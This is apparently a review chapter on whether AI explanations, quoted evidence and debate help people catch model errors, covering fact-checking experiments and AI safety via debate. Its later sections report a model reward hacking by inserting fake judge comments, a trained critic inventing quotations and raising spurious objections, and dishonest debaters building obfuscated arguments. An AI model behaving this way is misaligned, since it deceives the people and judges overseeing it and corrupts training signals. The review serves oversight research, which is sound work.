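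*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures verifiability with a score. It sorts a model's answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater judged it correctly without an explanation. The score is how often raters judge correctly with the explanation, averaged over the four groups. A rater who accepts every answer scores 50%, however accurate the model is.

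Nineteen undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working, so there was no sign that the working helped them. Language models that had to judge without reasoning first improved from 55% to 85% with the working. As in the mazes, the explanation seems to have been most useful to raters who couldn't easily work out the answer for themselves.

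Zhu and colleagues then compared seven models on five sets of questions, using language models as raters. The more accurate models tended to have lower verifiability scores, mainly because raters were worse at recognising these models' wrong answers. Training can also make wrong answers harder to recognise. After a training stage that taught one small model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones, raters who saw its explanations caught 60% of the wrong answers they had missed without them, down from 72% before that stage.

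Rewriting the explanations in a different style didn't help, and neither did matching their wording to the model's confidence. New information did help, whether it came from comparing the explanation with the model's other attempts at the same problem or from an outside fact-check. This supports Fok and Weld's emphasis on content that bears on the answer. The ranking of models is less certain to hold for human raters, since the human study was small and covered only mathematics.

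### When there is nothing to check

Fok and Weld accept that many tasks don't allow verification at all. Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants with a certain record will reoffend, and nothing in their files distinguishes them from the other 70. The best forecast for each defendant is that he won't reoffend, and it will be wrong for 30 of them. A judge who reads a perfectly clear explanation of that forecast can check whether the file lists the right arrests, but she still can't tell which 30 defendants will reoffend.

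An explanation may still reveal that a model's reasoning is badly wrong. In Fok and Weld's example, a model diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. A doctor who notices this knows only that she should ignore the model. She still has to make the diagnosis herself, because a model can be right for a bad reason. Mistakes this blatant are also rare, since a model more often goes wrong for a reason that looks sensible.

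Their table includes four results on reoffending or pretrial detention, and none showed complementary performance. All four used feature importance, so they can't show whether another kind of explanation would have done better. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they don't know how their account would apply to uncertain decisions, since every maze had a definite answer.

Guo and colleagues argue that information can be useful without verifying an answer. For example, the same notice on every case that a model is often unreliable doesn't verify any answer, but it could improve decisions by prompting people to use information the model lacks, such as what a judge has learned about a defendant in court. A record of how often similar forecasts of reoffending came true may therefore help the judge more than an account of how the model made this one.

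## Is it better to show people the evidence or the model's reasoning?

A model that checks facts by searching the web can show people the passages it found, the conclusions it drew from them, or both. Either could make an answer easier to verify, which is what Fok and Weld want from an explanation. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that quoted passages alone helped people when the model was right and didn't mislead them when it was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the model was right but did harm when it was wrong. In a later round with more practised people, the passages no longer helped.

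### The fact-checker and its parts

Participants judged whether individual sentences were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers Google's Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, was that certain nutrients fertilize algae. Three specially trained raters had already labelled each sentence, and their majority label counted as the truth.

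A second model, built from Gemini 1.5 Pro, checked the facts. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a verdict. A program confirmed that the quotations matched the search results word for word. The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The model's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that produced this verdict. For example, if the verdict was "accurate" in 20 of 33 valid runs, the confidence was 61%.

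Here, "the AI was wrong" means that the AI fact-checker misjudged a sentence, whether or not the chatbot got its facts right.

The fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. People who worked without it but could search the web were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% of the time by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues tested their displays mainly on these sentences, where people could still improve on the fact-checker's accuracy.

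### Ten ways to show the same work

The researchers compared ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group got no help. Another saw only the fact-checker's searches and their results, and a third also saw the quotations it had selected. Six more groups saw various combinations of its evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw two full write-ups, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The instructions warned everyone who got help that the information could be misleading.

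These are the average scores of individuals on the 280 sentences:

| What people saw | All sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposed write-ups | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

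The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row. The AI was right about 60.5% of these sentences, so

0.605 × 86% + 0.395 × (score when the AI was wrong) = 69.8%,

which gives about 45%. The same sum reproduces the published averages for people with no help and people with quotations.

Both displays made people more accurate when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, people shown the quotations recognised the error in 64% of cases, slightly more than people with no help, while people shown the full write-up recognised it in fewer than half. Signal detection sensitivity was about 0.85 with no help, 1.18 with the quotations and 0.95 with the full write-up. The reasoning and verdicts mostly made people more willing to agree with the AI.

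Reasoning may not be harmful by itself. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a verdict backed by either reasoning or a confidence score did significantly worse than the unaided group. People who saw only a verdict, or reasoning without a verdict, did somewhat worse, but those differences weren't statistically significant.

The quotations could help because they brought in information from outside the model, so the limit that Chen, Feng and colleagues proved doesn't apply to them. A quotation from a nutrition database may help even when the fact-checker misreads it, since a person can read it correctly. The model's selection still mattered, because accuracy improved with the quotations it chose but not with raw search results.

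The evidence that quotations help is weaker than it looks in the table. Their overall advantage over no help had a p-value of 0.023, but the researchers compared nine displays with the same unaided group, so one result at that level could easily be luck. Quotations also weren't significantly better than the full write-up overall. The evidence that the full write-up did harm when the AI was wrong is much stronger (p < 0.001).

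The two opposed write-ups didn't increase overreliance, but they didn't help when the AI was right either. Jain and colleagues had not trained the model to argue both sides, and this display had twice as much text as the next longest, so people may have ignored it. Unlike in multi-round debate, neither side could respond to the other.

Paying people for accuracy didn't solve the problem. In an extra experiment, people could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Unaided people scored 67.1% on the sentences the AI got wrong, compared with 61.4% without the bonus, so the money seems to have made them try harder. People who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided people on those sentences. Larger rewards reduced overreliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, but effort may help less when checking the AI means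 reading several web pages and an argument about them.

### Sending the uncertain cases to people

Jain and colleagues also used the confidence scores to divide the work. They accepted the fact-checker's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and used people's majority vote for the other 280 sentences. The gain over the AI alone was

280 × (0.713 − 0.605) ÷ 1,918 = 1.6 percentage points,

which raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. This is complementary performance, and it required no explanation at all.

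The researchers then collected new ratings from people who saw the quotations. The majority vote was now right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%.

Some of that second gain probably came from practice, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. They opened the new round to everyone who had taken part before and compared it with the first round, when people were new to the task. They also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which may have made both figures look too good.

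Routing also leaves many mistakes unreviewed. The fact-checker misjudged about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and only about 111 of those were among the 280 that people saw. The combined system automatically accepted the other 125 or so wrong verdicts because the fact-checker gave them with more confidence. An overseer would need another way to find those mistakes.

### What changed with practice

In a later round, the researchers gave the whole set of sentences to people from the same pool, who by then had done more fact-checking. Individuals working alone were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. On the 280 uncertain sentences they averaged 74.1%, slightly better than the earlier group did with quotations.

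| Later round | Combined accuracy with routing |
|---|---|
| No help | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Full write-up with confidence | 88.9% |

The quotations no longer made a significant difference. The full write-up with confidence scores lowered individuals' accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Perhaps practised people had learned to find good evidence themselves, so they didn't need the quotations but could still be misled by a persuasive wrong verdict.

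This makes it hard to settle permanently what to show. A display that helps new staff might stop helping them after a few months, and one that seems harmless at first might later hinder them. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers would have to keep adapting the help to the people who receive it.

### Passages, links and explanations

Two other experiments compared evidence with explanations written by a language model. The older one, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Some saw ten passages from Wikipedia. Others saw an explanation that GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, had written from the same passages.

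In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people factual yes-or-no questions that most people get wrong. Everyone saw an answer from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three web pages, and some with both.

| | What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
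|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| | Passages | 79% | 54% |
| | Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| | Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| | Explanations for both answers | 73% | 56% |
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| | Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| | Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| | Answer, links and explanation | 79.9% | 23.1% |

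Si and colleagues' results resemble DeepMind's. Explanations helped people more than evidence did when the AI was right, but when the AI was wrong, people with explanations did worse than people with no help. The study had only 16 people per group and used a model that is now very old, but Kim and colleagues found similar results with a larger sample and text from a later model.

In the two experiments without Theta, people who saw only evidence did not see the AI's verdict, so the evidence may have seemed to help partly because there was no wrong verdict to mislead them. In the Theta experiment, people always saw the AI's answer, and links still reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%.

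It's less clear how the links did this. People opened at least one in about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, but people who click may be more careful anyway. The linked pages were generally accurate and relevant, but most people who opened one when Theta was wrong still gave the wrong answer.

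Evidence also takes longer to use. Si and colleagues found that people needed 2.53 minutes per claim with the passages and 1.01 minutes with the explanation, though overall accuracy was almost the same (73% and 74%). People shown both took as long as those shown only the passages and were not significantly more accurate.

An explanation can expose a mistake if it contradicts itself. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with a wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent. That is a real improvement, but people still usually accepted an answer that its own explanation refuted. The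 researchers didn't plant the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

### When everyone can see the evidence

Explanations might do less harm if people can always check the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 people and a fact-checking model that was right about half of the claims. Everyone could open two documents on the same screen. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the model was uncertain, and a third saw only the verdict and a confidence score.

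People used the documents far more than Theta's users had used links. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Warren and colleagues think it helped that people didn't have to leave the page. But explanations partly replaced reading. People who were given an explanation opened all the documents 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 83% for people who were given none.

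People chose to use wrong advice in 39.5% of cases with the verdict explanation, 32.1% with the uncertainty explanation and 35.5% with neither. These differences weren't significant, and the researchers suggest that explanations need not cause overreliance when people also have the evidence. They may be right, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show that the evidence protected anyone. Acceptance of wrong advice was 4 points higher with the verdict explanation than with neither, about the same increase as with Theta's explanations when there were no links. People who didn't use the advice could only choose "do more research", so they could avoid a mistake without noticing it.

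*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a more recent model. Its 240 participants used photographs and specifications to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 advised them, and the researchers selected the cars so that its advice was right 75% of the time.

| | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice |
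|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about 3 percentage points because people followed correct advice more often. Mishra and colleagues count this as an improvement in appropriate reliance, but there was no sign that explanations helped people catch mistakes. People overrode wrong advice slightly less often when they saw explanations, though the difference was not statistically significant.

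The researchers also tried showing separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, expecting people to grow suspicious when the two disagreed. Instead, people took agreement as a reason to trust the overall advice, even though the researchers had made sure that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. When shown this extra detail about how the AI reached its answer, people overrode wrong advice 35.8% of the time, down from 41.9%.

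Most experiments of this kind record only whether people follow the advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people deal with false answers from AI systems, found that few researchers directly measured whether people became suspicious or checked anything. Recording which documents people open is a good start, but someone can open a document without reading it closely enough to find the error.

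### When there is no source to quote

For an arithmetic or logic problem, the model's reasoning is often the only thing to show people, so the practical choice is how to present it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people solutions by GPT-5, some of which contained a planted error, in six formats.

| | Preferred overall | Correct solutions wrongly flagged | Planted errors located |
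|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |

The plan was the most popular format, but people were much better at finding errors in plain reasoning. The series of smaller problems was most often chosen as the best format for locating errors, yet it led to the most false alarms. The sample was small, and Lim and colleagues could plant errors in the factual questions for only two of the six formats, so the formats' rates for locating errors come from different mixes of problems. Still, the result fits Buçinca and colleagues' earlier finding that people may prefer explanations that help them less.

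Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that long reasoning was repetitive and hard to follow, and some searched the web to check individual steps. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who agreed with a model's answer and trusted it more were less likely to notice errors in its reasoning. This is only a correlation, but people who already agree with a conclusion have little reason to read the steps closely.

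### Nobody had to predict the AI

The experiments by Jain, Si, Kim, Warren, Mishra and Lim bear only on error detection, because none of them measured how well people could predict the assistant. Evidence could even be worse than reasoning for prediction, because DeepMind's quotations let people judge a sentence without learning what the fact-checker concluded. A safety officer who wants to know how the fact-checker handles disputed claims might learn more from its reasoning and verdicts, but no one has tested that with these displays.

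Based on the published averages, people shown the quotations reached the same verdict as the hidden fact-checker for about 62% of the uncertain sentences, compared with 58% for people with no help. But they were trying to judge the sentences, not to predict the fact-checker's verdict, so treating these matches as predictions would repeat the mistake in the bird study by Tomczyk and colleagues.

### How accurate the AI has to be

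Whether evidence or an explanation leads to more correct answers depends on how often the AI is right. If p is the AI's accuracy, people's expected scores with the passages and with the explanations tested by Si and colleagues are equal when

0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) = 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p),

which gives p = 0.70. Below that accuracy, people do better with the passages, and above it they do better with the explanation. But the comparison should also include a person who accepts every answer, whose score is simply p.

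| | Explanations beat evidence when the AI's accuracy is above | Accepting every answer beats explanations when it is above |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 74% | 76% |
| Si and colleagues | 70% | 73% |
| Kim and colleagues | 75% | 44% |

On these figures, an explanation is almost never the best choice, however accurate the AI is. When the AI is accurate enough for explanations to beat evidence, people would usually do even better by accepting its answers without reading anything. The used-car experiment fits this pattern. The AI was right 75% of the time, while people made the right decision in 62% to 67% of cases, whatever they were shown.

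The calculation assumes that people's scores on the AI's right and wrong answers stay the same as its accuracy changes, which won't be exactly true. It also counts every mistake equally and leaves out the time people spend. But it supports DeepMind's division of labour if the only aim is to get the most answers right. The AI's high-confidence verdicts can stand, and people can judge the rest from the evidence, without seeing the AI's verdict, as long as the evidence still helps them.

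## Does hearing the opposing argument expose mistakes?

In DeepMind's fact-checking experiments, people who saw a write-up arguing for each verdict did no better than people with no help, but neither write-up could include a reply to the other. In a debate, each side can attack the other's argument, and it wins by convincing the judge that the other side is wrong. An opponent therefore has a reason to point out flaws that a model arguing for its own answer has no reason to mention.

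*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debate to train models on questions that people can't judge unaided. If an opponent exposes a model's mistakes, people should be able to grade the model more accurately during training.

### The game

Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge decides which debater gave her the most useful true information, and training makes the model better at winning. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

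Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument until they reach a point the judge can settle, rather than listing every advantage of each place. A debater that switches to Hawaii partway through loses.

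Hearing the opposing argument can make an answer checkable when a single explanation can't. In Fok and Weld's maze with three exits, an opponent could disprove a claim about the nearest exit by drawing a shorter path to another one, and the judge would only have to compare the two paths. If a strong opponent can't find a shorter path, there probably isn't one.

Irving and colleagues describe the gain in terms of logic. Let H be a judge who can make only quick checks, q the question, x an argument and y a reply. If she hears one argument, the judge can settle questions of the form

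there is an x such that H(q, x) = yes.

These are the problems with certificates, like the network that needs colouring. If she also hears a reply, she can settle questions of the form

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes.

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the question being debated. With enough turns, perfect debaters could help the judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time.

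Suppose a debater says how many prime numbers there are below 1,048,576 (2²⁰) and how many of them fall in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The debater then has to split that half in the same way. After 20 splits, only one number is left. The judge has to check that the counts add up at each split and whether that last number is prime, instead of checking a million numbers.

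The theorem assumes perfect debaters. Whether debate works with real models and human judges depends on whether "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call their central claim.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports one small experiment, in which an image classifier judged handwritten digits from only six pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. Then two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. They could choose misleading pixels but couldn't alter them. The true digit won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% when the dishonest debater didn't have to commit to one false digit in advance.

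### Mistakes that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes trials with human debaters and judges, many on physics questions. Dishonest debaters used ambiguous wording and avoided awkward questions, so Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them. But the researchers found no fix for what they call *obfuscated arguments*.

An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion, built so that some of its steps must be wrong but neither debater can tell which. The honest debater can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, which doesn't help the judge, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks ten at random will find it 1% of the time. Otherwise she will see ten correct steps, as she would in an honest argument.

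Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a huge number that has prime factors nobody can find. A dishonest debater claims it has no such factors, picks some number X, and argues that there is none below X and none above it. At least one of these statements is false, but an opponent who could reliably identify a false one could also find the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool a judge, but for every physics question they had studied, they could build arguments of this kind that they couldn't tell from honest ones.

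They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for someone to find a single flaw in it, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by arguments like that.

The theoretical replies concern how much work an honest debater must do. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation may be short in a form a model can check, but far too long to write out in steps a person can check. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that the original theory let the honest debater simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. They designed a version in which both debaters have realistic limits.

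In 2025 the same three researchers proposed *prover–estimator debate* to deal directly with obfuscated arguments. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, the problem is that a dishonest debater can, with little effort, force an honest opponent to solve a much harder problem. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models in prover–estimator debate on questions about long texts. They report misaligned incentives, even though they designed the rewards to match the theory's assumptions.

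### Judges who can't see the text

To test debate before models knew much more than people, researchers gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. Julian Michael describes the usual design in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The debaters have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and argue about a question on it. The judge hasn't read the story, but the debaters can show her verified quotations from it. In the consultancy version, a single adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training from human feedback, in which a person grades one model's answer without hearing an opponent.

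Early results were uneven, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between language models improved judges' accuracy, and improved it more when they optimised the debaters to persuade. Another team led by Kenton (2024) got mixed results on tasks without a text hidden from the judge.

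When both debaters become more persuasive, judges can get closer to the truth, because the honest side should benefit more if a true answer is easier to defend. A consultant, however, has no opponent to rebut its arguments as it becomes more persuasive.

The hidden text probably accounts for part of the success. Debaters can show the judge evidence she couldn't otherwise see, and each has a reason to look for passages that damage its opponent's case. DeepMind's display of quotations was similar, and it also helped people at first. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) kept the hidden text but trained the debaters. An earlier attempt at training debaters hadn't significantly improved judges' accuracy.

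### Judges who already have an opinion

Irving and colleagues worried about *belief bias*, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 68 people with strong views about COVID-19, half of them mainstream and half sceptical. Participants judged factual claims, such as whether homemade masks block less than surgical ones, before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with access to sources, and participants could question them.

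*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covered less familiar subjects, such as nuclear fusion and lab-grown embryo models. The researchers split 507 participants among five versions of the experiment, and each person saw only one debate or consultancy. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both the true and the false statement, in three turns of at most 100 words each.

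| | | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Both experiments favour debate, but Carro and colleagues' result is weaker than it looks. Their debate group started well below the 50% that guessing would give, so part of its improvement may be a recovery from an unlucky start. The group also finished 9 points ahead of the consultancy group, and with fewer than 100 people in each, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

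Two more groups read debates before discussing them with others. Judging by the published percentages, about 320 people in the three groups answered the same question before and after a debate, and their accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. That is probably a better estimate of the benefit. About four in ten answers were still wrong after the debate, even though every debate included the case for the right answer.

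Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote of several judges might reduce belief bias. The idea seems promising. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers into votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

In the COVID-19 experiment, the benefit of debate depended on what people already believed. Those with mainstream views finished 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy, largely because consultants talked them out of correct answers. They gave up a right answer in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. Consultancy also helped sceptics, so they finished only 4.7 points higher with debate, a difference that could be due to chance.

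Debate also made people's confidence a little more realistic. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between someone's confidence in an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. People scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, but someone who always claimed 50% confidence would score 0.25.

### How often the lone adviser is right

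Consultancy is a harsh baseline, because half of the advice is wrong. Rahman and colleagues' figures show what happened in each case. People ended up with the right answer in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for it, and in 37% when the consultant argued against it. If a lone adviser is right a share p of the time, people would do as well with it as with debate when

0.84p + 0.37(1 − p) = 0.70,

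which gives p = 0.70. By then, accepting everything the adviser said would also be right 70% of the time. So for someone who only wants the most right answers, debate is worth the trouble mainly when the model is wrong more than three times in ten.

Someone who has to catch a model's mistakes should care more about the 37%, which debate raised to 70% in this experiment because the judge always heard the other side. The true benefit would probably be smaller, since the claims a model gets wrong are likely to be harder. The opponent is also often a copy of the same model, so it may share the mistake and have no good case to make.

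### When the judge is a model

Since people are slow and expensive, training by debate would need language models to do most of the judging. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, models that received no special instructions already answered most questions correctly without debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

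The researchers also told some models to hold a false belief about the topic, to see whether debate would correct it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy under these instructions rose from 4% to 20%, but with Claude Sonnet 4 it fell from 13% to 8%. A model given these instructions is a poor substitute for a person who is honestly mistaken, because it may keep to its false belief just to follow them.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information she lacks, and less when she has to revise a belief. Elasky and colleagues (2026) report consistent evidence in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which tested debate on code, logic and maths problems and let the critic agree with solutions it assessed as correct. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.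 Rebuttals added nothing to the critic's opening speech, so the judge seems to have benefited from the objection itself.

### An alternative that is also wrong

An explanation can mention a rival answer without anyone arguing for it. In a *contrastive explanation*, the AI explains why it chose one option rather than another that the person might have expected. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested these explanations on 628 people, who picked the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters. For one character, a retired woman who wanted both muscle and flexibility, the AI explained why it had chosen pilates over resistance training, which it said many people would pick.

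Contrastive explanations didn't help people resist the AI's mistakes. People followed its wrong suggestions 58% of the time, the same rate as with ordinary explanations. Making people choose first didn't help either (59%), although it had reduced overreliance in the earlier study of meals. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that explaining why the AI's choice was better than the person's own was especially persuasive.

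Unlike a debate, these explanations always argue for the AI's choice, and they never included a case for the right exercise when the AI was wrong. The alternative was also wrong in those cases, because the researchers used the most popular wrong answer as the AI's mistake and the second most popular wrong answer as the alternative. In Si and colleagues' fact-checking study, explanations for both answers always included a case for the right one, and people caught many more of the AI's mistakes with them than with the AI's own explanation alone.

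The contrastive explanations did teach people about exercise. On later questions without AI, people who had seen contrastive explanations were right 47% of the time, compared with 39% for those who had seen ordinary explanations and 32% for those who had practised alone. The experiment didn't test whether this knowledge made people better at finding the AI's errors.

### Training a model against its critic

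Kenton and colleagues tested debate in the role Irving and colleagues intended for it. In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), one model produces answers, another judges them, and training makes the first model more likely to produce answers that the judge rates highly. The danger is *reward hacking*, in which the first model learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of solving the task.

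The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In debate, it also saw a critique written by the same model that wrote the solution. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, for example, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

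In the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert fake comments attributed to the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments also shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver didn't learn these tricks, and the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as at the start.

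| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Rewards based on the true answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on the true answers. It raised peak accuracy by only 2 points, and the researchers put more weight on the gain lasting. Without true answers, nobody can tell when a model has peaked, so a method that holds its accuracy is safer than one whose accuracy rises and then collapses.

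In early trials without a word limit, however, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on maths problems with a weaker judge. The solutions became more accurate in that study too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge's errors got worse. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells's problems were easier, and that the starting model could already solve and judge most of them. It therefore had less to gain from learning to find real mistakes.

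Even in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, the critic became less honest. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was right. Later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because each concession reduced its reward. Some of its objections identified steps that the solver had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. The judge could learn very little from the mere fact that the critic objected, so it had to work out whether each objection was sound.

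A weaker judge did worse at this. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to 50 words, the critic began inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. The judge often accepted these claims. When the researchers let the solver reply, its replies were full of capital letters and accusations, but the verdicts became more accurate, and the solutions became almost as accurate as those from ordinary debate with the stronger judge.

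In another test, the researchers trained the critic on its own, using the true answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A critic can therefore detect a mistake and still fail to convince the judge of it.

All of this evidence comes from problems with a single correct answer. Kenton and colleagues expect that judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones when a question has no single correct answer, and debate would be most useful for those questions.

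### What a debate reveals about the debaters

Most of these debates would be little help in predicting a model, because Rahman, Carro and their colleagues assigned the sides and had copies of the same model argue for both. The transcripts therefore don't show which answer the model would have given if asked directly. A careful reader might be able to guess, because Carro and others (2025) had earlier reported that models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe.

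When debaters choose their own answers, as Irving and colleagues intended, the transcript shows the model's own answer to that question, but it may be a poor guide to how it will answer others. Barnes and Christiano note that even an honest debater may have to give an argument that doesn't follow its own reasoning, because it reached the answer through intuitions it can't justify to the judge. The judge can check such an argument, but she would be wrong to expect the model to reason that way next time.

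One of their rules might reveal more. They saved a copy of the debater at each statement, and the opponent could later question that copy, which had no access to the rest of the debate. They introduced this to stop debaters from changing what they meant, but the copy's replies also show what the model says when the question changes slightly, which is what a person has to predict in counterfactual simulation.

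The debates from late in Kenton and colleagues' training also show that explanations can make a model predictable without exposing its mistakes. Anyone who read a few of them could predict, almost always correctly, that the critic would object to the next solution, but this wouldn't help them decide whether the solution was wrong.

None of these experiments asked judges to predict a debater's answers. The closest is a version of Carro and colleagues' experiment in which about 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the questions they had answered beforehand, and the researchers suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. But the result was not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests), and the likely range was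 49% to 67%. Answers were also scored on whether they were true, not on whether they matched what Claude would have said.

Hong and Roth's counterfactual simulation test could measure what is missing here if the debate about the first question replaced the explanation.

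## What happens when language models are trained to explain themselves better?

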